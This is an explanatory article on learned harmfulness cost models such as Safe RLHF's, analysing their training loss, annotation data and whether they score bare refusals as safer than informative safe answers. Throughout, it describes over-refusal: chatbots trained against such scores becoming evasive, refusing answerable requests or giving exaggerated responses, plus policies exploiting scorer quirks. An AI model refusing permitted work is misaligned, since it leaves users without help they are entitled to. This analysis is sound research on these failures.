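# Why learned harmfulness cost models rate refusals as the safest output

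## What a harmfulness cost model is and what the claim about refusals says

A harmfulness cost model is a neural network that takes a request and a chatbot's response and returns a single number, which is higher for more harmful responses. The network learns to score responses from examples in which people judged which responses were harmful and which of two was worse. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot's language model to give high-scoring responses less often.

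The claim is that these networks give refusals their lowest scores, meaning "safest", and so score them lower than equally safe answers that also inform the user. A chatbot trained against such a score could become prone to over-refusal, which means declining requests it could answer safely. This concern predates cost models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions, and that one objectionable query could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this behavior to the crowdworkers who judged its responses and rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs.

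### From comparisons to a score

Most scorers of this kind are trained on comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers saw two responses at a time from the earlier Anthropic assistant and chose the more helpful and honest one. When their task was to provoke the model into bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), they chose the more harmful one.

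A statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a score R, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities it implies fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore don't set a zero point, so they can show that A is less harmful than B but not that A is safe.

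The finished scorer then replaces the people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the model it started as. At this stage, human judgement reaches the policy only through the scorer, so the policy adapts to the scorer's mistakes as readily as to its correct ratings.

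### The Safe RLHF pipeline

The best-known cost model belongs to Safe RLHF, a method that a team at Peking University released in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR the next year. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) observed that asking annotators for a single overall preference forces each of them to weigh helpfulness against harm in their own way, so they collected separate judgements of the two.

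Each prompt had three to six sampled responses. Annotators first gave each response a safety label, which marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm when read with its prompt. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A harmlessness pair is two responses to one prompt, with a judgement of which does less harm. Annotators agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and about 67% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with about 62% when they gave one overall preference.

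The team trained two networks on these judgements. Both started as LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons to give higher numbers to more helpful responses. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. The labels supply a zero point, which comparisons lack, because the training loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

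The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost down. Ideally every response would cost less than zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average:

maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ limit

Here R is the reward model's score and C is the cost model's. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

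A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, enforces the limit by penalizing the policy by λ times the cost of its responses. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and shrinks when the average falls below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight.

This arrangement makes the ordering of safe responses matter. Training in effect values each response at R − λC, which keeps rising as the cost falls below zero. In an invented example, a refusal has reward −2 and cost −8, while an informative, safe answer has reward 3 and cost −2. At λ = 1 the refusal is worth 6 and the answer 5, so training favours the refusal. At λ = 0.5 the refusal is worth 2 and the answer 4, so training favours the answer. Averaging costs adds a further incentive to refuse, because under a limit of 0 one refusal at −8 offsets one harmful response at +8. How much over-refusal results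 depends on the real scores and on how long λ stays high.

The method remains in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its reward and cost signals from the Peking University team's published networks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to text generation, leaving the model unchanged.

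### Four ways to respond

Responses called "refusals" differ a good deal in what they give the user. For example, the question "Which over-the-counter medicines are dangerous to take together?" is sensitive because the person asking might intend harm, but any pharmacist would answer it.

| Response type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines and adds nothing of substance | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
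| Reasoned refusal | Declines, and gives reasons, facts or another way to get help | "I can't list dangerous combinations, because someone could use the list to cause an injury. A pharmacist can check the medicines you take. If you are thinking of hurting yourself, please call a crisis line now." |
| Safe substantive answer | Gives useful content without enabling harm | "Avoid taking two products that both contain paracetamol (acetaminophen). Many cold remedies include it, and too much damages the liver. Ibuprofen taken with aspirin raises the risk of bleeding. Check the active ingredients, and ask a pharmacist if you take anything else." |
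| Unsafe compliance | Supplies harmful content | A response that treats the question as a request for a method of poisoning and sets out what to use and how |

Researchers define refusals differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes a "safe-completion", which gives high-level guidance on a restricted subject, from a refusal that offers a rationale and alternatives. Under the annotation rules in *WildGuard* (2024), a response that helps with part of a request but declines the rest counts as a refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) classifies much the same behaviour as "safe partial compliance". A result about refusals under the *WildGuard* rules may therefore include responses that other researchers would call answers.

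Bare refusals are also less common, at least in one recent sample. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 23% of the refusals were bare, while 70% gave an ethical reason. A finding that holds only for one-line apologies would cover a minority of those models' refusals.

### Three claims in one

The statement that cost models rate refusals as the safest output runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

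1. Refusals score as safe.
2. Refusals score as safer than safe substantive answers.
3. The wording of refusals, and not the absence of harm, produces the low score.

Any sound cost model should satisfy the first claim. A response that declines to explain how to poison someone gives no such explanation, so scoring it above zero would be an error. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), refusals also fall in the lowest category of the harm scale that human raters use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cost model making this kind of error. The Safe RLHF cost model gave 0.70, on the unsafe side of zero, to a response that tells the user social engineering is dangerous and not to attempt it. One example cannot show how common such errors are. Nobody disputes that refusals should score as safe, and finding that most of them do would not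 be new. The dispute is about the other two claims.

Testing whether refusals score below safe substantive answers requires comparing two safe responses to the same prompt. Researchers usually compare a refusal with unsafe compliance, which does not test the claim. In their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response, captioned "Safe but Helpless", declines and mentions illegality, while the other, captioned "Unsafe but Helpful", starts to give advice. The slides include no response that is both safe and helpful, and for that request it is hard to think of one beyond a good refusal. The medicine question is a better test because a safe answer exists.

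Even a clear gap in favour of refusals would not prove that the cost model is wrong. One can argue that it measures only harm, that any list of drug interactions carries some small risk that an apology does not, and that crediting useful content is the reward model's job. This argument has some force, but withholding information can also cause harm. Someone already taking two paracetamol products, for example, is worse off if they aren't warned. The argument also holds only if the size of the gap matches the size of the risk, because the gap determines how much helpfulness the policy loses in training.

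The idea of harmlessness also doesn't require refusals to score highest. The scoring guide in *Pragma-VL* (2026) runs from −2 to 2 and assigns 0 to a bare refusal of a sensitive query; a refusal must include an explanation to earn 1 or 2. Yuan and colleagues use a safety score with a maximum of 1 for full compliance with the content policy, so a bare refusal and a safe substantive answer can tie. They use a separate helpfulness score to distinguish the two.

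The claim about wording is that refusal phrases themselves lower the cost score. Apologies and phrases such as "I cannot" are surface cues that often accompany safe responses but don't make them safe. If a network has learned to rely on these cues instead of harm, it has learned a shortcut. Harmful responses can also contain refusal wording. When Dai and colleagues asked their first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, its response began and ended with a refusal but discussed suitable weapons in between. A cost model that tracks harm should give that response a high score, whereas a shortcut would lower the score. Testing for a shortcut requires keeping the content fixed and changing only the wording.

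Either of the last two claims can also be true without the other. A network might score refusals lowest only because they contain nothing dangerous, in which case adding an apology to a harmful answer would not change its score. Another might lower the score of anything that opens with an apology but still score informative answers lower than bare refusals, because its annotators judged those answers less harmful.

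### Other scorers and how far their results carry over

Much of the evidence on how machines rate refusals comes from scorers other than cost models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated judges increasingly replace human preference labels in safety training, and several kinds of scorer now do work similar to a cost model's.

A reward model scores responses by how much people prefer them. In Safe RLHF that means helpfulness only, but most reward models are trained on overall preferences, so their scores mix usefulness, tone and safety. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five of these general reward models on responses ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. If such a model gives bare refusals low scores, the reason may be that they are unhelpful, and a cost model trained only on harm judgements could still rate them safest. High scores for refusals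 would be a little stronger as evidence that a cost model would also rate them well, because the refusals would have scored highly despite being unhelpful.

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or not, usually so that a company can filter them. It learns from labels on single examples, not from comparisons between responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces Qwen3Guard, which classifies responses as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately reports whether each is a refusal. These labels do not rank one safe response above another. A guard's probability of harm is a continuous score, but it will be near zero for any two plainly safe responses, while a cost model can score them many points apart. Guard models are therefore weak evidence on whether refusals outrank safe answers.

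Guard models are better evidence on wording, because the Safe RLHF cost model also learns partly from safety labels, and both kinds of network could learn the same shortcut from apologies paired with "safe" labels. But Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards varied widely in how much they relied on refusal wording, and that those trained on more diverse safe responses relied on it less. Guards and cost models may also differ in what they count as harmful. In the Qwen3Guard report, the guard model LlamaGuard3-8B reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 84.5 on the HarmBench test set but only 45.2 against the labels of SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Peking University group. No guard in the comparison exceeded 70.5 on SafeRLHF.

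The names do not always match these divisions. Pandit and colleagues call their scorer a cost model, but they train it the way a guard is trained, on safe-or-unsafe labels without comparisons, and its output runs from 0 to 1.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), its verdict can be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. Its criteria come largely from the prompt, and they can differ from a cost model's even within one project. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the harmlessness of their finished models, and their prompt asked it to score responses higher for following the user's instructions and, if they were safe, for giving more helpful information. A bare refusal could therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to harm. Judges also differ from one another. In *Safer or Luckier?*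 (2025), most judges rated a response as safer when it opened with an apology, but Command R tended to rate it as less safe.

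## What the training loss implies when safe answers are missing

The loss that trains the Safe RLHF cost model depends only on the scores of two responses, which one annotators judged more harmful, and whether they labelled each one safe. It contains no term for refusals, but a network trained with it can still score refusals lower than equally safe answers if the training data contain few or no such answers.

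### How the loss is built

Each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt. Call the one that annotators judged more harmful M, and the other one L. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that judgement as σ(C(M) − C(L)), where C is the cost score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

comparison loss = −log σ(C(M) − C(L))

This quantity is close to zero when M scores well above L, and it grows without limit as M falls below L.

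A safety label concerns a single response, so Dai and colleagues supply a comparison by imagining a response to the same prompt that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Nobody has to write this response, because the calculation uses only its cost. An unsafe response should be more harmful than the borderline one, and the formula gives that outcome a probability of σ(C − 0), or σ(C). A safe response should be less harmful than the borderline one, with probability σ(0 − C), or σ(−C). If s is +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one, σ(s × C) covers both cases.

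The loss for one pair adds the comparison and the two labels, and training minimises its average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(C(M) − C(L)) − log σ(s(M) × C(M)) − log σ(s(L) × C(L))

Suppose M is unsafe and L is safe. If both score 0, each of the three terms equals 0.69 and the loss is 2.08. If M scores +3 and L scores −3, the comparison term falls to 0.002 and each label term to 0.05, for a total of 0.10.

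Most of that improvement comes early, but the loss never reaches its minimum. The label term pushes the score of a safe response down with a strength of σ(C), which is 0.5 at a score of 0, about 0.05 at −3 and 0.0003 at −8. Because the push never stops completely, the formula above sets no floor for safe scores. In practice, weight decay limits how far they fall by shrinking the network's weights during training. Dai and colleagues also added a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared score in the second and third rounds, but not in the first. With that penalty, an unsafe response and a safe one would settle near +3 and −3 if nothing else affected them.

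### What the labels contribute

To see what the safety labels add, Dai and colleagues trained a version of the first-round cost model on comparisons alone. On test data, it predicted 69.5% of the annotators' preferences but only 55.4% of their safety labels, slightly better than a coin toss. The full cost model from the same round predicted 74.47% of the preferences and 95.62% of the labels.

Without labels, the model's scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that the team could find no workable threshold, so moving the zero point would not have helped. The comparison term may explain this overlap. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for another leaves the comparison loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, whereas labels tie every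 prompt to the same zero.

Labels alone also worked poorly. Policy training improved harmlessness much less when the cost signal was the raw output of a safety classifier than when it was the full cost model. Two safe responses both have s = −1, so the label term treats them identically, and only the comparison term can rank one as less harmful. If refusals are never compared directly with safe substantive answers, the model's ranking of the two has to come from something else.

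### A cost model with two features

A very small cost model shows where the order can come from. Suppose it can detect only two things about a response: whether it contains harmful content, and whether it contains refusal wording. Each feature has the value +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the score is a weighted sum:

C = a × (harmful content) + b × (refusal wording)

Suppose also that every training pair compares an unsafe compliance with a bare refusal. The unsafe compliance has harmful content and no refusal wording, so it scores a − b. The refusal has the opposite features and scores b − a. The loss therefore depends only on a − b. If training stops when a − b = 3, any other weights with the same difference fit the data equally well.

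| Response | Content only (a = 3, b = 0) | Even split (a = 1.5, b = −1.5) | Wording only (a = 0, b = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Bare refusal | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Safe substantive answer | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Harmful text with refusal wording | +3 | 0 | −3 |

All three models rank every training pair and predict every label correctly. They would also score perfectly on a test set from the same source, because it would contain only the two kinds of response on which they agree. They disagree about the two kinds missing from the data. With the even split, a safe substantive answer scores at the border of unsafe, three points above a refusal, although no annotator has judged such an answer. Harmful text with an apology attached gets the same score as the safe answer.

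All of these models have the same loss, and so does one biased against refusals. With a = 4 and b = 1, the training scores are still +3 and −3, but a safe substantive answer scores −5, below the refusal. Which model training produces depends on how it searches for weights.

### Why training tends to split the weight

Weight decay favours the even split because it adds a penalty proportional to a² + b². This sum is 9 for both the content-only and wording-only models and 4.5 for the even split, the smallest value possible when the weights differ by 3.

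Starting with small weights gives the same result without any penalty. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the features of the examples. In these data, harmful content and refusal wording always have opposite values, so any step that raises *a* also lowers *b* by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal and opposite throughout training.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves the general theorem behind this for linear classifiers trained with a logistic loss, the type used here, on data that a straight boundary can divide without error. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the closest examples. In the two-feature example, that direction is the even split. This convergence can be slow. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*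 (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, late training mostly makes the weights larger while gradually turning them towards this solution.

A short training run may therefore preserve some of what the network had already learned. Suppose the example starts at a = 2 and b = 0, so that the score already depends on harm but not on wording. Training until the weights differ by 3 takes it to a = 2.5 and b = −0.5, where a refusal scores −3 and a safe answer −2. The refusal still scores lower, but by one point instead of three. The Safe RLHF cost models began from a pretrained language model and trained for only two passes over the data, so they may resemble this case more than a start from zero. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to them, because it concerns plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, have different biases.

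The split is even in the table only because both features have the same scale, and it can also be uneven in the other direction. If refusal wording had the values +2 and −2, the smallest weights that keep the training scores at +3 and −3 would be a = 0.6 and b = −1.2. A safe answer would then score +1.8, on the unsafe side of zero, and harmful text with refusal wording would score −1.8, on the safe side. Refusal wording could plausibly be the larger signal in a real network, since refusals repeat a few stock phrases while harmful content covers many subjects, from fraud to poisons. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require measurements of real scorers.

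A few safe answers in the data may not fix the problem, even though they show that a response can be harmless without being worded as a refusal. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason why. Its linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples in which one feature always indicated the right label. A second feature, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label about 90% of the time. The other features were noise. The classifier labelled every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

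The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by fitting their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large in scale and there are enough irrelevant features to exploit. A cost model could similarly memorise a handful of safe substantive answers while still treating refusal wording as the main sign of safety.

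One explanation for why networks learn shortcuts is that training favours wide margins, and one proposed remedy is to use losses that encourage equal margins on all examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that this preference can't be the whole cause, because networks also learn shortcuts when trained with a squared-error loss, which doesn't favour ever wider margins.

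### What changes when safe answers are added

Enough safe substantive answers in the training pairs determine the weights of the two-feature model. Suppose half of the pairs now compare an unsafe compliance with a safe answer. These two responses have the same wording feature and differ only in harmful content. To keep unsafe compliance at +3 and both kinds of safe response at −3, the weights must be a = 3 and b = 0. This is the content-only model, which gives refusals and safe answers the same cost.

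Comparisons between safe answers and refusals then break the tie. If annotators judge the refusal to be the more harmful of the two, the comparison pushes b above zero, because refusal wording is the only difference between them. With a = 3.5, b = 1 and a constant of 0.5 added to every score, the results are:

- safe substantive answer: −4
- bare refusal: −2
- unsafe compliance: +3

The refusal still counts as safe, but it is no longer the safest response. At these scores, the model gives an 88% probability that an annotator would call the refusal more harmful than the answer. If annotators had consistently judged the answer more harmful, b would have become negative and the refusal would have scored lowest. The network would then have learned the annotators' opinion rather than a shortcut.

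Oddly, this model raises harmful text with refusal wording to +5, above plain unsafe compliance, because a weighted sum must give refusal wording the same effect in every response. A neural network can learn to treat an apology followed by a recipe for poison differently from an apology alone, provided that the data contain both.

The same can happen with features other than refusal. If every safe response in a dataset were a bulleted list and every unsafe one were plain prose, the loss would allow the cost model to assign lower costs to bulleted lists.

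### Low refusal scores without a shortcut

Refusals can also get the lowest scores for reasons unrelated to confusing wording with content. One reason is that annotators disagree more about some responses than others. If a fraction p of the labels for a kind of response are "unsafe", the score that minimizes the label term is log(p / (1 − p)). This is −4.6 for responses that annotators mark unsafe 1% of the time and −2.2 for those they mark unsafe 10% of the time.

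The score therefore partly reflects how consistently annotators agree that a response is safe. A one-line apology contains little to object to, so its labels are probably almost unanimous. An answer about drug interactions will probably draw a few "unsafe" labels even if most annotators approve of it. This could produce a two-point gap in score even if the typical annotator saw no difference in harm between the two responses. The answer's higher score is right if the dissenting labels reflect a real risk that most annotators missed. If those labels are careless mistakes, the score penalises the answer for being longer and harder to judge.

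How often a kind of response appears in the data can have a similar effect. Suppose each kind had its own adjustable score, which started at zero and changed only through the label term. After the same long period of training, a kind that appeared ten times as often as another would score about 2.3 points lower, even if annotators had labelled every example of both safe. The penalty on squared scores would eventually close this gap, since it also applies more often to the more common kind. Without the penalty, a dataset with many refusals and few safe answers could give refusals the lower score just because the network has trained on them more.

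### Can comparisons make a safe response unsafe?

A more serious criticism of the loss is that it can push safe responses across the zero line. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must mark one as more harmful, and the comparison term raises that response's score. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, by a growing margin as the number of responses per prompt increases, because K responses yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K labels. If they are right, the model could classify a safe, substantive answer as unsafe when annotators ranked it as more harmful than a refusal.

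Their counterexample uses five responses. It fixes the score of a very safe response at −0.9 and asks where training would put a second response, also labelled safe but always judged the more harmful of the two. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on the second response's score, C₂, is:

N × [−log σ(C₂ + 0.9)] + K × [−log σ(−C₂)]

The comparisons raise C₂ and the labels lower it. Five responses give N = 10 comparisons and K = 5 labels, or two comparisons per label. The two effects balance at a score of about +0.12, just on the unsafe side of zero.

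The Safe RLHF loss, however, counts both labels every time a pair appears, so a response in four pairs has its label counted four times. Ten comparisons involving the second response would count its label ten times, whereas the counterexample counts it five times. Replacing K with N gives C₂ = −0.45, half the score of the safer response. The second response remains safe, and adding more responses doesn't change the result.

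The result doesn't depend on the choice of −0.9. At a score of zero, a safe label pushes the score down with a strength of 0.5, while a comparison with a response that already scores below zero pushes it up with less than that, so the net push is downward. If each response can be scored independently and the annotations are consistent, the scores that minimise the Safe RLHF loss always put safe responses below zero. Inconsistent annotations can break this rule, for example when annotators label a response safe but rank it as more harmful than one they labelled unsafe.

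The counterexample depends on the safer response's score. If that score is −3 instead of −0.9, the second response's score settles at about −1.1, even when labels count only once per response. Raising it to zero would then take roughly 22 responses, but Dai and colleagues collected between three and six per prompt.

The objection is stronger against an earlier version of the loss. *BeaverTails* (2023), by many of the same researchers, averages the label term over single responses instead of adding both labels for each pair, which halves the weight of the labels. A response that loses all its comparisons to responses at −0.9 would again settle at about +0.12. But the ratio of two to one is the same for three responses as for thirty, so the problem doesn't grow with the number of responses, contrary to what Pandit and colleagues suggest.

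Their second calculation fails for a simpler reason. It puts the safe response in the position that the Safe RLHF formula reserves for the more harmful one. The safe response scores −0.92 and the unsafe one 2.61, so the loss of 12.2 appears to be a heavy penalty for a correct ranking. With the two responses in the right positions, the loss is 0.44.

The rest of the argument concerns the size of the gap between safe responses. If annotators always judge a substantive answer to be more harmful than a refusal, the balance puts the answer's score halfway between the refusal's score and zero. For example, the answer scores −1.5 when the refusal scores −3, and −4 when the refusal scores −8. Both responses count as safe, but the gap between them grows as the refusal's score falls. Pandit and colleagues' examples of safe responses with positive scores need a different explanation, such as noisy labels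 or reliance on surface cues like the one in the two-feature model.

### Why scores far below zero matter

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". The lower the safe responses score, the more harmful responses the limit allows. Suppose every harmful response scores +8 and the limit is zero. The policy can meet the limit with up to 20% of its responses harmful if every safe response scores −2, and up to 50% if every safe response scores −8.

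The compensation works through λ, the weight on cost, which training adjusts according to a moving average of costs across all prompts. Very low costs on some prompts therefore reduce the penalty for harm on the others. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a harmful one with reward 6 and cost +8, and a safe one with reward 3 and cost −2. At λ = 1, the safe response is worth 5 and the harmful one −2. If enough refusals elsewhere bring λ down to 0.2, the safe response is worth 3.4 and the harmful one 4.4, so training begins to favour the harmful response on this prompt.

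Results from trained models fit this account. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, the average cost fell to −6.92. Yet only 76.74% of the outputs scored zero or less, and the rest were unsafe. For the average to be that low, the safe outputs must have averaged below −9. In another experiment, they started with a model whose average cost already met the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

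These figures, which come from the Peking University team's own cost model, show that safe scores can fall far enough to offset a substantial number of harmful responses, but not how many of the low-scoring outputs were refusals.

Other researchers have also criticized limits on average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit with a requirement on the whole distribution of costs, so that the trained policy produces high-cost responses less often than the model it started from. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found the same weakness outside language models. It tested standard methods for limiting average cost on three simulated navigation tasks, and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

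Very low refusal scores can also lead to over-refusal when no harmful response needs offsetting. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the limit is −3, so a policy can break it even if all its responses are safe. Dai and colleagues describe this setting in their slides as a way to "overshoot the constraint". Suppose every request in the training set has a safe substantive answer that scores −2, while a refusal scores −8. A policy that always gave the safe answer would average −2 and break the limit, so λ would rise until the policy changed its behaviour. If only refusals scored below −2, the policy would have to refuse at least one request in six to bring its average down to −3.

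## What harmlessness datasets contain and what annotators were told

Refusals scored lowest in the two-feature example because every safe response in its data was a refusal. Of the public datasets used to train these scorers, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons come closest to that pattern. The Peking University datasets, on which the best-known cost models were trained, match it much less closely. Their annotation guide even ranked a bare refusal below a more substantive safe answer.

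### Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data from conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the instructions, which were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". After each comparison, the conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked as more harmful. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Helpfulness comparisons came from a separate task.

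The training loss is the same whether annotators are asked to pick the more harmful reply or the less harmful one, because either question puts the two replies in the same order. But the conversation continues from the reply they pick, so when they are asked for the more harmful one, both candidates in each later turn follow the worse of two earlier replies. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of the data come from these later turns. A chatbot that has just begun to plan a burglary is probably less likely to produce a good reply that leads away from the subject than one at the start of a conversation.

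The researchers also discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference. A worker looking for harm will often see little difference between a refusal and a harmless, informative reply, so the filter may have removed many of the pairs from which a scorer could have learned how the two compare.

Of about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 used replies from an early 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a plain language model shown some sample dialogues with a good assistant. The other 2,000 used replies that an early scorer had selected from several attempts, usually 16. Anthropic later collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from models it had trained with RLHF, which gave better and better answers, but it collected no harmlessness comparisons from them.

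### Anthropic's explanation for evasive models

Many of the policies that Anthropic trained earlier in the project gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They reasoned that a model can probably score very well on a red-teaming prompt just by replying that it can't answer. That requires it to recognise harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

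Their measurements fit this account. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. The scorer therefore rated the policy's replies to harmful requests above almost all the replies it had been trained on.

The researchers wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. Their data contained few examples of this beyond the first turn, and they wrote that models could learn from the dataset what to avoid but not what to do. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. The researchers also advised others to have workers choose the best reply. In early versions of the task, workers had picked the least harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, and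 some made mistakes because they found this confusing.

This explanation differs from the one in *Constitutional AI*, which is that workers rewarded evasive replies. Both may be true, but they call for different remedies. If the data merely lacks good replies, adding them should help. But if workers prefer an evasive reply even when they see a good one beside it, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would reinforce the evasiveness. The 2022 team did not run an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations.

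In one experiment, the team trained scorers on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, always using 42,000 in total. Guessing would pick the reply that workers had found more helpful about half the time, but scorers trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than that. They must have learned to penalize something common in helpful replies.

That is a reason for concern about cost models, which also learn only from judgements of harm. It doesn't show that refusals score best, because the helpfulness test wasn't built from pairs of a refusal and an answer. The scorers might have given lower scores for detail, confidence or willingness to follow instructions. Adding helpfulness comparisons removed most of the problem, and larger scorers were less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

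Scorers trained on both kinds of comparison could also err in the opposite direction. On a separate set of test comparisons, one such scorer made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored an error-filled account of US presidential elections far above a reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search.

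### How BeaverTails separates labels from rankings

*BeaverTails* pairs provocative opening questions with model-written responses, so the responses don't continue conversations that have already gone wrong. The questions come from an earlier red-teaming collection and a set of Chinese safety prompts. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote several responses to each question. In the first release, three-quarters of the questions had three responses and most of the rest had six.

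Annotators first labeled responses for safety, then ranked them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, a two-stage process that Dai and colleagues later used for Safe RLHF. The safety labels were based on 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. Annotators saw the labels while ranking, and in the harmlessness ranking they had to place every safe response above every unsafe one. Annotators who thought a label was wrong could flag it for the research team.

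For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked responses in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch. Annotators and researchers disagreed about what a harmless response to a harmful question looks like, how correct a response had to be to count as harmless, and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The team then split the task, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

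Safe responses make up 42.68% of the 30,207 responses in the first release. The second release contains 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct prompt-response pairs, and 44.64% of the annotations are "safe".

The safe label covers much more than refusals. The annotation guide's examples of safe responses include a list of four-letter slang words and an account of an election in Ukraine, given in reply to a question about the events of January 6th. The second response is wrong, but the guide labels it safe because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. Alpaca-7B could also give safe answers to hostile questions. When the researchers asked it how to "get rid of" homeless people, it suggested affordable housing, treatment for mental illness and drug problems, and support from local communities.

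Responses in the first release average 61 words, so it is unlikely that most are one-line apologies. But that average includes unsafe responses, so the safe ones could be shorter. Some safe responses may also be nonsense, because the researchers used a sampling setting that makes word choice more random, and the same group later reported garbled text in the dataset.

In the second release, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If all comparisons were equally hard and annotators judged independently, each would have chosen the more common answer about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.

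Annotators probably agreed even less about pairs of safe responses, because the rule that safe outranks unsafe already determines the order of pairs with one of each. Comparisons between safe responses therefore support only small differences in cost on average, although annotators may have agreed more on some kinds of pair than on others. If a trained cost model scores refusals many points below safe answers, much of that gap probably comes from another source, such as the safety labels.

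### What annotators read about refusals

The guide for the second stage classes a flat refusal as safe and compares it to a "non-stick pan", an expression for someone to whom no blame sticks. But *BeaverTails* annotators were told to rank a response as safer if it offered more advice, guidance, objective facts, legal basis and moral guidelines. Dai and colleagues based the Safe RLHF guides on the same documents.

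An annotator who followed the guide would mark a bare refusal as more harmful than another safe response whenever the other response was more informative. This contradicts the simple account, in which annotators teach the cost model that declining is always best. In the two-feature example, comparisons like that pushed the refusal's score above the safe answer's. So if a cost model scored bare refusals lowest, either its data must have contained too few of these comparisons or the annotators must have ignored the guide when labeling them.

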